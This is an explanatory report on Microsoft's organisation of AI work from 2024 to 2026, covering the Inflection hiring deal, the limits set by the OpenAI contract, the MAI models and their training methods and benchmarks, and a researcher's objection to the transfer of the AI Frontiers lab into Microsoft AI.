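# Microsoft Research and Microsoft AI under Mustafa Suleyman

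## How Microsoft divided AI work between Microsoft Research and Microsoft AI

Microsoft has two organisations that do advanced work on artificial intelligence. Richard Rashid, Bill Gates and Nathan Myhrvold founded Microsoft Research, the company's laboratory, in 1991. More than a thousand computer scientists, physicists, engineers and mathematicians work in its labs, from Redmond, Washington, to Beijing, Bengaluru and Cambridge, England. Microsoft AI is a business division. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, created it in March 2024 and put it under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind (the London AI lab now owned by Google) and of the start-up Inflection. The division began with consumer products such as the Copilot assistant. By the end of 2026, Copilot had moved to another executive, and Microsoft AI was building the company's own large models and had absorbed AI Frontiers,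 a Microsoft Research lab.

The division of work depends a good deal on the kind of model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. A small model has far fewer parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so it costs much less to run. Microsoft licenses frontier models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and has its own family of small models, called Phi. Since August 2025 it has also had a line of "MAI models" that Microsoft AI trains itself.

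Microsoft Research publishes its work openly and studies quantum computing, cryptography, economics and health as well as AI. It has always had a commercial purpose too, since its founders wanted results to reach Microsoft's products as well as journals. Peter Lee, who led the labs from September 2022, joined Microsoft in 2010 from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and had earlier headed the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon University. According to his official biography, The Conference Board's *Dr. Peter Lee*, the president of Microsoft Research leads the labs and incubates products and lines of business that grow out of research.

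Under Lee, the labs also worked on models. Researchers there founded the AI Frontiers lab in October 2023. Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* lists small language models, synthetic training data and agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, among their work since then. By July 2024, Microsoft Research's *Mission of AI Frontiers* listed foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build products, first among the lab's subjects. So Microsoft Research already had a model-building lab when Nadella set up a second organisation beside it.

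### The Inflection deal

Suleyman, the researcher Karén Simonyan and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman founded Inflection, a consumer AI company, in March 2022. It trained its own language models and offered a chatbot, Pi, which it distinguished from rivals by emphasizing emotional intelligence. Microsoft had invested in Inflection and lent it money. Microsoft hired Suleyman and Simonyan without buying the company, and announced the hires on 19 March 2024. Most of Inflection's 70 employees went with them, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024).

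*Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, describes the contracts that went with the hiring. Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection staff and took a non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property as it stood on the day of signing. Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring in return for a separate payment. Microsoft also increased its existing line of credit to Inflection, loosened the conditions on it, and agreed to lend back some of the departed engineers for technical support during a transition.

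The regulator redacted the sums, so the figures come from press reports. Fast Company's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* reports that Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence, which let it sell access to Inflection's model through its Azure cloud. Both companies confirmed that figure to the magazine. The waiver cost another $33 million by the same account, or around $30 million according to a person quoted by the Daily Maverick (2024). The headline's estimate of more than $1 billion is less certain because it includes the pay packages of the people who moved and rests on one unnamed source.

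An internal document seen by Fast Company shows that Inflection expected to spend $380 million buying out its shareholders, which helps explain why the licence cost so much. First-round investors would get $1.50 for each dollar they had invested, and investors from the June 2023 round would get $1.10. Fast Company thought this money might come out of the $653 million Microsoft paid for the licence and a waiver. If so, more than half of that payment went to Inflection's owners, much as it would have in an acquisition. The Decoder thought the arrangement looked like a covert takeover.

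Inflection kept its name, its chatbot and the rights to its models, but very few of the people who had made them. It turned from consumers to businesses, as an "AI studio" that would help other firms train and adapt models. It also had more computing capacity than it now needed. The Daily Maverick reported that Inflection was trying to pass some of it on and wanted a partial refund from CoreWeave, its cloud supplier.

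The CMA opened its merger inquiry on 16 July 2024, according to its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024), and cleared the deal on 4 September. Before assessing any harm to competition, it had to decide whether hiring people can be a merger, and it held that it can. It reasoned that in a field where technology dates quickly, the development team is the core of the business, and a team with its know-how may count as an enterprise even without other assets. This deal also included the licence. It met the legal test of size because the two companies together had more than 25% of chatbot visits in the UK. Inflection added at most five percentage points to that share, and much of it depended on the CMA's decision to count ChatGPT on Microsoft's side, on the ground that Microsoft could materially influence OpenAI's policy.

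The CMA saw no realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition. Pi had very few users and had not added many, rivals could copy its features, and none of the potential business customers who spoke to the CMA preferred Inflection's models to more established ones.

Microsoft had told the CMA that it never wanted all of Inflection, since it already had Copilot and did not need a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. The CMA found that internal documents supported this "to an extent" and pointed to further motives, which it removed from the published text. It also concluded that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's capacity to develop both foundation models and chatbots. Microsoft AI therefore had, from its first day, people who could build models, whatever its official task was.

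### The memo of 19 March 2024

Microsoft AI's task was modest. In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, Nadella told employees that the new organisation would be "focused on advancing Copilot and our other consumer AI products and research". "Research" here seems to mean only consumer AI research, since Nadella later wrote of "our consumer AI research and product making", though the first phrase could also be read as covering research of any kind.

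Mikhail Parakhin's entire team, which ran Copilot, the search engine Bing and the browser Edge, moved to Suleyman. So did Misha Bilenko's GenAI team, whose work included small language models. Nadella did not describe the GenAI team's job, but its transfer gave Suleyman model builders from inside Microsoft as well as those from Inflection.

Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, remained responsible for AI strategy across the company, including system architecture, partnerships and the coordination of AI work between divisions. Rajesh Jha kept Copilot for Microsoft 365, the version that works inside Word, Excel and the other office programs. For two years, the consumer and workplace versions of Copilot were run by different executives.

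Nadella did not name Microsoft Research in the memo, and covered it only with a general assurance that no other organisation would change. Lee's labs lost nothing, but Nadella did not say how AI research would be divided between them and Suleyman's group. He assigned neither of them the development of frontier models, and wrote that Microsoft would continue to build infrastructure "in support of OpenAI’s foundation model roadmap" and products on top of OpenAI's models.

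### What the OpenAI agreement allowed

Microsoft left frontier AI development to OpenAI for contractual as well as strategic reasons. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that Microsoft's deal with OpenAI had barred it from doing its own research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system as capable as a person at most mental tasks, and had capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Suleyman called this "a big limitation" for a business as large as Microsoft.

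A cap of this kind mainly limits pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data, because that stage uses most of the computing. The arithmetic needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so a developer who doubles the parameters under a fixed cap has to halve the data. This rules out scaling, the practice of improving models by using more of everything at once, which had produced the frontier models of the period. Small models fit under the cap, which would help to explain why Microsoft's own work before 2025 is best known for them, though the company may have had other reasons, such as cost.

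The agreement not to pursue AGI is better supported than the cap on model size. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) also reports the agreement, while the evidence for the cap is Goldman and Kahn's account, with Suleyman's comment, and they give no figure. Suleyman also had a stake in the matter because he led a division that had yet to produce a frontier model. Still, Microsoft AI released its first models in August 2025, before Suleyman described Microsoft as free, which fits a limit on size better than a ban on training.

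Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their partnership in 2025. According to Suleyman, Microsoft could now pursue superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, while continuing to work with OpenAI. Goldman and Kahn quote him calling the result "a best-of-both environment". Microsoft had also sought to extend the partnership through 2030 to keep early access to OpenAI's best models and intellectual property.

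On 6 November 2025, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, which he would lead with Simonyan as chief scientist. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that other leading researchers in the division would move to the new work. The team had already recruited from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft placed this team, its first publicly declared attempt at frontier AI, in Microsoft AI, the division that ran Bing, rather than in Microsoft Research, its large and long-established laboratory.

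### The changes of 2026

Suleyman was responsible for both the products and the models for four months, until 17 March 2026, when he and Nadella published a pair of memos under the title *Announcing Copilot leadership update*. Nadella combined the consumer and business versions of Copilot under Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive who had run product and growth at Microsoft AI. Andreou would report to Nadella, as would Suleyman, who remained responsible for the models.

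Nadella wanted those models to affect real products, cost less to run, fit business needs better, and deliver "the next set of research breakthroughs". In 2024 he had tied Suleyman's research to consumers, but he now left out that limit. Companies ordinarily expect breakthroughs from their research laboratories, yet neither Nadella nor Suleyman mentioned Microsoft Research.

Suleyman wrote in his memo that he had come to Microsoft "with an overriding mission: to create Superintelligence". That may have been his hope, but it is hard to reconcile with the job Nadella announced in 2024, and Fortune reported that the contract with OpenAI ruled it out at the time. He and Nadella both wrote that they had been planning the new structure for a while, though the memos are their own account. The separation was incomplete. Andreou kept a secondary reporting line to Suleyman, who said he would stay involved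 in much of the division's daily business, and both men joined a five-person leadership team for Copilot.

The merger went ahead quickly on the product side. Constantin (2026), in *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot*, reported that by June Andreou oversaw more than 11,000 people and had combined the two Copilot teams. Ryan Roslansky, another member of the leadership team, announced his departure around the start of October. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*, reported that the heads of Office and Teams moved under Charles Lamanna, who runs the platform beneath Copilot, and that Jon Friedman, the chief design officer of Microsoft 365, moved under Andreou. Andreou still reported to Nadella, with the secondary reporting line to Suleyman.

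Microsoft Research also got a new head in March 2026. GeekWire reported that Igor Tsyganskiy took over from Lee while remaining Microsoft's global chief information security officer. Tsyganskiy wrote that foundational research was essential to Microsoft's success and that turning it into "real-world impact" was equally important. Lee became president of Microsoft Science, a unit for the physical, biological and medical sciences. He said the role was "designed to reduce my management responsibilities" and leave him more time for technical work.

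Stiffler (2026), in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*, reported on 1 October that Lee had announced his departure that week. Lee told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*, that after 16 years at Microsoft he planned to advise the Mercedes Formula 1 team on AI. About two weeks earlier, on 14 September, the AI Frontiers lab had announced in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2026) that it had joined Microsoft AI. The two events are not necessarily linked, since Lee had stopped running Microsoft Research half a year earlier and Herrera placed his exit in a wider run of executive departures.

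Ali Farhadi was the new day-to-day leader of the Superintelligence team by August, when Foley (2026) interviewed him for *Microsoft 2.5*. Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in late November, when *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith, 2026) described his warnings about AI that improves AI.

In the table below, "open" means that the evidence doesn't settle the point. Most of these points concern small models, which both AI Frontiers in Microsoft Research and the GenAI team in Microsoft AI worked on.

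| | Consumer products | Frontier models | Small models | Long-term research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **March 2024** | Suleyman (Microsoft AI) | OpenAI, under licence; Scott responsible for partnerships | AI Frontiers (Microsoft Research) and GenAI team (Microsoft AI); split between them open | Lee (Microsoft Research) |
| **November 2025** | Suleyman (Microsoft AI) | OpenAI, under licence; Superintelligence team (Microsoft AI) just announced | AI Frontiers (Microsoft Research); Microsoft AI's share open | Lee (Microsoft Research) |
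| **March 2026** | Andreou for Copilot; Bing and Edge open | Suleyman (Microsoft AI); OpenAI, under licence | AI Frontiers (Microsoft Research); Microsoft AI's share open | Tsyganskiy (Microsoft Research); Lee (Microsoft Science) |
| **December 2026** | Andreou for Copilot; Bing and Edge open | Suleyman (Microsoft AI), with Farhadi leading the Superintelligence team; OpenAI, under licence | Microsoft AI, now with AI Frontiers; any work left at Microsoft Research open | Tsyganskiy (Microsoft Research), in post since March; Lee's successor at Microsoft Science open |

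## Microsoft AI's case for one large model-building lab

In August 2025, Suleyman told Albergotti that Microsoft, as one of the largest companies in the world, had to have the expertise to create the strongest models itself (*Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*, 2025). Three months later, with the limits in the OpenAI contract gone, he told Goldman and Kahn that his division had been working on a "self-sufficiency effort" for about a year and would need several more years. The effort took a large investment in chips, but Suleyman put more weight on a team culture aimed at the "absolute frontier". He told Axios he expected the new Superintelligence team to produce frontier models in a year or two.

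Self-sufficiency meant that Microsoft would keep using OpenAI's models but also have an alternative to them. The Stack, a technology news site, interpreted Microsoft's June 2026 models as a declaration that the company would not replace a "fraught dependency" on OpenAI with a similar one on Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

The reason for having one large lab is scaling. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the transcript of its keynote at Microsoft's June 2026 developer conference, says that "Intelligence is now a function of compute." It also says that the computing power behind frontier models had grown a trillion-fold in 15 years and would grow another thousand-fold in the next few. If more computing reliably makes better models, two labs with half the chips each will produce two weaker models, because each lab has to cut both parameters and data by about 30%.

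The parts of the work also depend on one another, and a lab that controls all of them can change one to suit another. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) lists "self-sufficiency across the entire stack" as one of three principles, covering everything from Microsoft's own chips to the software for the last stages of training. John Langford, who helped found AI Frontiers, agrees that scaling works but, in *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026), criticizes the lab's philosophy as "aggressively not research".

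The third part of the case is cost, and it is the part closest to Nadella's memo of March 2026, in which he asked for models that were cheaper to run. A company that owns its model can train a small version for a single job instead of licensing one at the size its maker chose. Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, wrote that a Microsoft model tuned for Excel matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and was up to ten times more efficient. By late July, the version in live use matched GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks, according to Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026). A small specialised model has its best chance on common tasks, so these results support the argument more for routine work than for difficult requests.

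Microsoft also designs its own chip, the Maia 200. At the same keynote, Microsoft AI reported 1.4 times the performance per watt when its models ran entirely on that chip, which would cut the electricity needed for a given amount of work by nearly 30%.

The lab hired academics to help carry this out. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reported that Ali Farhadi, the former chief executive of the institute (Ai2), was joining the Superintelligence team with Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2 in 2014. Hajishirzi led its open language model, OLMo, and Krishna works on models that combine text with images. All three kept their university posts. By August 2026 Farhadi was a corporate vice president, and told Foley that self-sufficiency was a long-term mission. His team worked almost entirely on Microsoft's own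 frontier models, which he also wanted to tune for particular industries.

### Humanist superintelligence

Suleyman calls the goal humanist superintelligence, which *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) defines as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. Such systems would be "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", with limits on how far they act on their own. He contrasts them with an unbounded system that keeps improving itself, and writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how anyone could guarantee such a system's safety. He thinks narrower systems should be easier to contain and would still bring almost all the benefits.

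His main example was medicine. Microsoft AI's program MAI-DxO scored 85% on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s diagnostic puzzles, on which he said doctors score about 20% at most. He also hoped for a cheap AI companion for everyone who wants one, and for help developing clean energy.

The models that followed fit this description only in part. Microsoft AI's largest models are general-purpose and are specialised later through tuning. In June 2026, for instance, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system, announced a healthcare model that Mayo would own. By then Suleyman was defining humanist superintelligence as AI that serves people and organisations and remains under their control. The AI no longer had to be narrow. This makes the definition easier to reconcile with a lab built around scaling, but it also removes the feature that was supposed to make the systems easier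 to contain.

### The first models, 2024 to 2026

Microsoft was working on a large model well before it announced a superintelligence team. In May 2024, two months after Suleyman's arrival, press reports described an in-house model called MAI-1 with about 500 billion parameters. On 28 August 2025 Microsoft AI announced the first release under that name, MAI-1-preview, a text model that it thought could help power Copilot. It also announced MAI-Voice-1, a speech model that produces a minute of audio in under a second on a single chip.

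Microsoft AI trained MAI-1-preview on roughly 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while xAI had used more than 100,000 for its Grok model. Suleyman was then arguing for economy, and told Albergotti that the model was "punching way above its weight" because the team had chosen its data carefully and had not used computing power on text from which the model would learn little. Albergotti did not expect the models to amaze anyone, but thought the move was probably crucial for Microsoft in the long run.

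On 2 June 2026 Microsoft AI announced seven models. They included MAI-Thinking-1, which reasons in writing before it answers, and MAI-Code-1-Flash, a coding model with 5 billion active parameters. The others handled images, transcription and speech. The Stack pointed out that five of the seven were updates of existing Microsoft models. MAI-Thinking-1 was the company's first reasoning model, and it reached public preview by 12 August.

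### The hill-climbing machine and MAI-Thinking-1

Suleyman presented the June models as products of a "hill-climbing machine". In computing, hill climbing is a search method that repeatedly makes a small change and keeps it if the result improves. He uses the phrase for an organisation that can keep improving its models in this way as it adds computing power, data and better tests. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on the reasoning model, applies the phrase to the whole set of data pipelines, training software, practice tasks, evaluations and safety tests.

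The method is easiest to see in the way the team tests a new design. It trains a "ladder" of models, from 365 million active parameters upwards, and measures how well each predicts text it has not seen. It then fits a curve to the results of the existing design:

L = A·C^(−α) + E

Here L is the prediction error, C is the computing power used in training, and A, α and E are fitted constants. E is the error that would remain however much computing power the team added. If a new design reaches error L, the old one would have needed computing power of (A/(L − E))^(1/α) to match it. The new design's efficiency gain is that amount divided by the computing power it used, and anything above 1 is an improvement. The team repeats the test at several sizes because many improvements shrink as models grow.

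One such test concerned the mixture of experts, a design that divides some of a model's layers into many small blocks, or experts, and uses only a few for each piece of text. MAI-Thinking-1 has 512 experts in each of these layers and uses eight at a time, so about 35 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters are active. The team tried putting experts in every layer instead of every second one. Two versions of this came within 6% of the existing design when measured by the amount of arithmetic, but they were 18% and 27% worse when measured by training time, so the team kept the alternating layout.

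Microsoft AI pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens (words and parts of words), using about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. It then trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens, with more emphasis on mathematics, science and code. The resulting model could predict text but had not been trained on any examples of step-by-step reasoning.

It acquired that skill through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training makes successful behaviour more likely. For each problem the model wrote 128 answers, and each received a score, R. The team then compared every answer with its group:

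advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

If 32 of the 128 answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. When the answers are all right or all wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the team used only problems that the model solved between 10% and 80% of the time.

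The team did this separately for three specialist models: one for mathematics, science and competitive programming, one for carrying out software tasks with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. The team then collected good answers from all three and trained a single model to reproduce them. Mathematics, science and coding made up 56% of these examples but 89% of the text, because their solutions are long. A short final round of reinforcement learning improved safety and style and reduced needless refusals. That round still had to include some mathematics and coding, because reasoning slowly got worse without them.

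Microsoft AI also reused solutions from its earlier runs, training the new starting model on about a million of them when a run broke down or a better base model became available. Skills therefore passed from one generation to the next, which is good evidence that the "machine" is more than a slogan. The largest reinforcement learning run used 4,864 chips, of which 4,096 only generated answers. Few laboratories can run an experiment of that size, which supports the argument for concentration.

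The resulting model was competitive without being the best. These are percentage scores on four tests, with the rivals' figures taken from their makers' own publications:

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97.0 | 99.8 | — | — |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.2 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 52.8 | 53.4 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
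| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 46.0 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 66.7 |

Microsoft AI conceded that MAI-Thinking-1 "does not lead the field". It attributed the model's weak Terminal-Bench result partly to having no training tasks of that kind. Professional raters at Surge, an outside firm, compared answers to 1,276 tasks without knowing which model had written them. They preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model than Opus.

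### Distillation and synthetic data

Merging the three specialists was a form of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Microsoft AI's policy rules out distillation only from other companies' models. Microsoft AI argues that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited", because a model that imitates another is tied to that model's design choices and adapts poorly to new situations. The company also wants to be able to account for everything that shaped a model. The policy follows from the aim of self-sufficiency, since a lab that depends on a rival's outputs would have trouble overtaking that rival.

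Microsoft AI used no text generated by language models in pretraining, and tried to remove such text from the web pages it had collected. It was less strict in later stages. The training for helpfulness included some synthetic data, and Microsoft AI used language models to extract science questions from textbooks, rewrite them and grade many of the answers.

Microsoft's Phi team took nearly the opposite approach. It had larger models, at first OpenAI's GPT-3.5, write textbook-style passages and exercises, which made up a substantial part of the pretraining data. Such clear, dense text helps a small model learn a lot on a small budget. It also means that the small model gets some of its knowledge from a larger one. The team could accept this because it was not trying to build the strongest model available.

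Suleyman went further in June, writing that the lab had built every component itself, "from architecture to training pipeline to post-training". But the technical report credits Google's Gemma 3 for the pattern of the attention layers, which relate each word to others in the text, and Nvidia for the design of the expert layers. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is OpenAI's. Microsoft AI is independent in its data and training runs, but like other labs it borrows published designs.

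### MAI-Base-2 and the comparison with OpenAI

Microsoft AI (2026) announced its next base model, MAI-Base-2, on 15 October. A base model has been through pretraining but not the later stages that turn it into a product. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reported that the team had trained it for 38 days in August and September on 16,000 GB200 chips, twice as many as for its predecessor.

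MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion, or about 3%, are active. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes, so MAI-Base-2 needs about 160 billion operations per token. If it used all its parameters, it would need 5.6 trillion, or 35 times as many. Activating fewer parameters reduces computation in both training and serving customers, but it doesn't reduce memory use, because every expert has to be ready for use. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, so Microsoft has to spread it over many chips and needs heavy use to keep them busy.

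The new model has experts in every layer, a layout the team had rejected for MAI-Thinking-1 because it was slow. The layout became practical after better handling of memory and of uneven loads between experts raised these layers' use of the chips' capacity from 24% to 35%. This is the clearest example of the advantage Microsoft AI claims for a lab that controls both a model's design and the software that trains it.

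Le Monde Informatique reported that, by Microsoft AI's measurements, MAI-Base-2 was 6.3 to 12.7 times more compute-efficient than MAI-Base-1, the base of MAI-Thinking-1. It needed 4.2 to 12.3 times less computation than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, a Chinese model, to reach similar results. Suleyman told employees that the new model needed a twelfth of DeepSeek's computing, which is near the top of that range if he meant the same DeepSeek model.

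He made a bolder comparison at the same staff meeting, according to a Business Insider report that 凤凰网 relayed in *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026). He said that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the computing power. The comparison covered only pretraining. Microsoft had privately tested how well each model predicted patterns in data, and relied on confidential technical information about OpenAI's model. The result therefore does not show how the finished products compare or what either costs to serve. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

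A more open test followed in November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs publish their models' log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, where lower is better. Faisal (2026) reported in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* that Suleyman answered with a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's model on OpenAI's evaluation set. OpenAI gave scores of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its newest models. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, Microsoft's model gave the correct token a typical probability of about 44%, GPT-4 about 40%, and OpenAI's newest models more than 45%.

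Suleyman now described his model as "in the same ballpark" as the one underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. This was a weaker claim than he had made to employees in October, though the two tests used different data and the claims could both be true. Either way, the figures put Microsoft close to OpenAI in pretraining but still behind OpenAI's newest models.

### Quality and price in November 2026

On 17 November Microsoft AI released another seven models, and this time it led with price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) gives these comparisons for coding and security:

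- MAI Code 2 has 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the quality of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price.
- MAI Code 2 Flash, a smaller version, matches GPT-6 Luna at 65% of the price and Haiku 5.5 at 20%.
- MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats GPT-6 Astra on one security test, CyberGymE2E, at less than 2% of the cost per task.

If these figures hold in practice, most customers with routine coding work would have good reason to choose Microsoft's models. But the figures are Microsoft's own, and the coding comparison uses OpenAI's Sol and Luna rather than its flagship, Astra. A gap of two or four points can also matter more than it seems if the tasks the cheaper model fails are the difficult ones that customers pay most for.

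Outside rankings are more relevant to Microsoft's image and transcription models. According to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, Microsoft announced that MAI-Image-2.6 had debuted in second place on Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Microsoft AI also advertises MAI-Transcribe-2's leading accuracy scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

Low prices are weaker evidence for the argument about cost, since Microsoft sets them and can accept a thin margin or a loss to win customers. The designs also support that argument, because a model with few active parameters needs less arithmetic per token. MAI-Thinking-1 starts at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, according to IntuitionLabs. It was still the reasoning model on Microsoft AI's product list after the November release, although the company had built MAI-Base-2 as the foundation for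 the next generation.

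## The researchers' case and the transfer of AI Frontiers

The most detailed public objection to Microsoft AI's approach comes from John Langford, who helped found Microsoft Research's New York lab and, in 2023, AI Frontiers. He is the main developer of Vowpal Wabbit, a machine-learning program dating from 2007, and was president of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026). Langford published his objection in a post on 6 November 2026, after leaving Microsoft. His is the only account of much of what happened inside the lab.

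### Why researchers founded AI Frontiers

Langford helped to start AI Frontiers because he thought Microsoft Research left its researchers alone too much. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, he concluded that one person with a clever idea could no longer compete. Other research groups put so much support behind their projects that a lone researcher would finish late. The results would also convince no one, because a new method has to beat strong baselines (existing methods at their best), and one person could not assemble those. Several colleagues agreed.

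Microsoft Research's usual practice, by contrast, was to let researchers choose their own work. Doug Burger, who runs its core labs, described it in Analyse Asia's *How Microsoft Research Balances Exploration and Impact Globally with Doug Burger*, an interview from when Peter Lee was still his boss. "I can't tell anyone what to do," Burger said, and neither could Lee. Both could offer an opinion, but a researcher was free to spend 15 years on one problem. Burger called this "part of our contract".

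AI Frontiers gave up some of that freedom. Langford places its way of working "somewhere in the messy middle" between top-down direction and bottom-up initiative, and admits that disagreements were sometimes hard to resolve. In its profile of Ece Kamar, the managing director, Microsoft Research called AI Frontiers a "non-geographical, mission-focused lab", meaning that its members shared a purpose but did not need to share a site. One result was larger teams. The June 2026 paper on Fara-1.5, which Microsoft Research lists among the lab's publications, has 15 authors, a large number for a lab of about 50 people even if some of the 15 worked elsewhere.

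Langford says the lab was often very short of computing power, but he gives no figures. He co-authored a paper on a new model design, the Full Bandwidth Transformer, and EconoTimes reported that its largest tests used models with one billion parameters and 400 billion tokens of text. Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1 had 35 times as many active parameters and was pretrained on 75 times as many tokens, which took roughly 2,600 times as much computation. This comparison overstates the lab's shortage, because researchers test new designs on small models even when they have plenty of chips. But small tests can't show whether a design still helps in a very large model, and Microsoft AI had enough chips to test that.

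Langford also describes much duplicated work. AI Frontiers kept its code in one shared repository, open by default to everyone in Microsoft Research, which included a working pipeline for pretraining small models. Such a pipeline takes substantial effort to build, and he knew of at least four attempts, three of them in code that the rest of Microsoft Research could not see. This duplication is a fair argument for combining the groups, as Microsoft later did with two of its organisations.

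### What the lab made

Most of the lab's work concerned agents. In late 2023 it released AutoGen, open-source software for building systems of several agents. Kamar explained in Tech Brew's *Microsoft researcher on the future of AI agents* that one agent, the orchestrator, divides a problem into steps, assigns each to the agent best suited to it, and combines the results. Magentic-One is a general-purpose system of several agents for complex tasks. Fara is a family of small models that operate a computer on a person's behalf. The lab also counts the small Phi models among its products.

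Kamar gave the interview at the end of 2024, when she estimated that the best agents could reliably do 30% to 35% of the tasks her lab set them, compared with about 85% for a person. She expected improvements in memory and learning to narrow the gap. She regarded a large model as one component of a system, and thought that an agent with a single job could often run on a small specialised model. But she welcomed any advance in large models, and said she had no data on whether the returns to scaling would diminish. With those views, she could work in a scaling lab more easily than Langford could.

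Langford's own group in New York worked on the models themselves. He lists three results. Next Latent is a training objective that he says enables models to extrapolate. Dion3 is an improved version of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The Full Bandwidth Transformer uses recursion, feeding a model's internal results back into it, to get more from the same parameters. The papers on Dion3 and the Full Bandwidth Transformer date from August 2026, a few weeks before the lab moved.

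### The transfer of September 2026

In an announcement on the lab's page on 14 September 2026, Microsoft Research called Microsoft AI "a natural fit" because it focused on humanist superintelligence and on systems that serve people by solving real problems. The lab would pursue the "same goal" of research on agents and models. Microsoft Research listed the lab's three subjects in the same words it had used in April: adaptive agents, the reliability of agents, and how agents and people might work together. The page still included a promise to publish research and contribute to open source.

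Langford dates the move to early September and writes that "we did good work and were non-consensually reorged away". He accepts that a merger could have made sense on the surface, since it would concentrate effort and each side was ahead in some areas. He thinks it failed because the leaders from Inflection had an incompatible philosophy. He also writes that there was "plenty of evidence that they just did not really want us", but does not give any of it.

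Both accounts agree that the lab moved, but only Langford says it moved against its members' will. He knows whether he consented and, as one of the leaders, probably knows whether the other leaders did, but he does not report what the other 50 or so people thought. The announcement does not show that the members agreed, either. It uses "we" throughout, as if the whole lab were speaking, but a company would be unlikely to mention a dispute in such a notice.

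Langford also says that "AI Frontiers is over", which seems to contradict Microsoft. EconoTimes pointed out that he does not specify whether he means the original group or the larger lab. The original group seems more likely, because he sends his best wishes to the people who are staying. Microsoft could keep the lab's name and subjects while losing its founders and their way of working. He mentions only one immediate consequence, that the lab's researchers would take no interns in the coming year.

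### Langford's argument against scaling alone

Langford begins by conceding that plenty of evidence shows bigger models make better predictions, and that a business can forecast the returns to scaling far more reliably than the returns to research. Microsoft AI makes such forecasts by fitting curves to its ladder of small models, but nobody can draw a curve for an idea that hasn't been tried. So a manager who has promised a better model by a certain date has good reason to choose scaling.

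He argues that managers then make the mistake of dropping research altogether, although its returns are "real and significant". Some invented numbers illustrate how a sensible manager could do this. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power and can use 10 of them on ten experiments, each with a one-in-ten chance of doubling the efficiency of training. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. One success lets the remaining 90 units do the work of 180. If all ten fail, the lab has only the 90. On average it has the equivalent of about 149 units, compared with 100 without research, but about one time in three it ends up worse off. A manager who can't risk that outcome will choose scaling and forgo the larger average gain.

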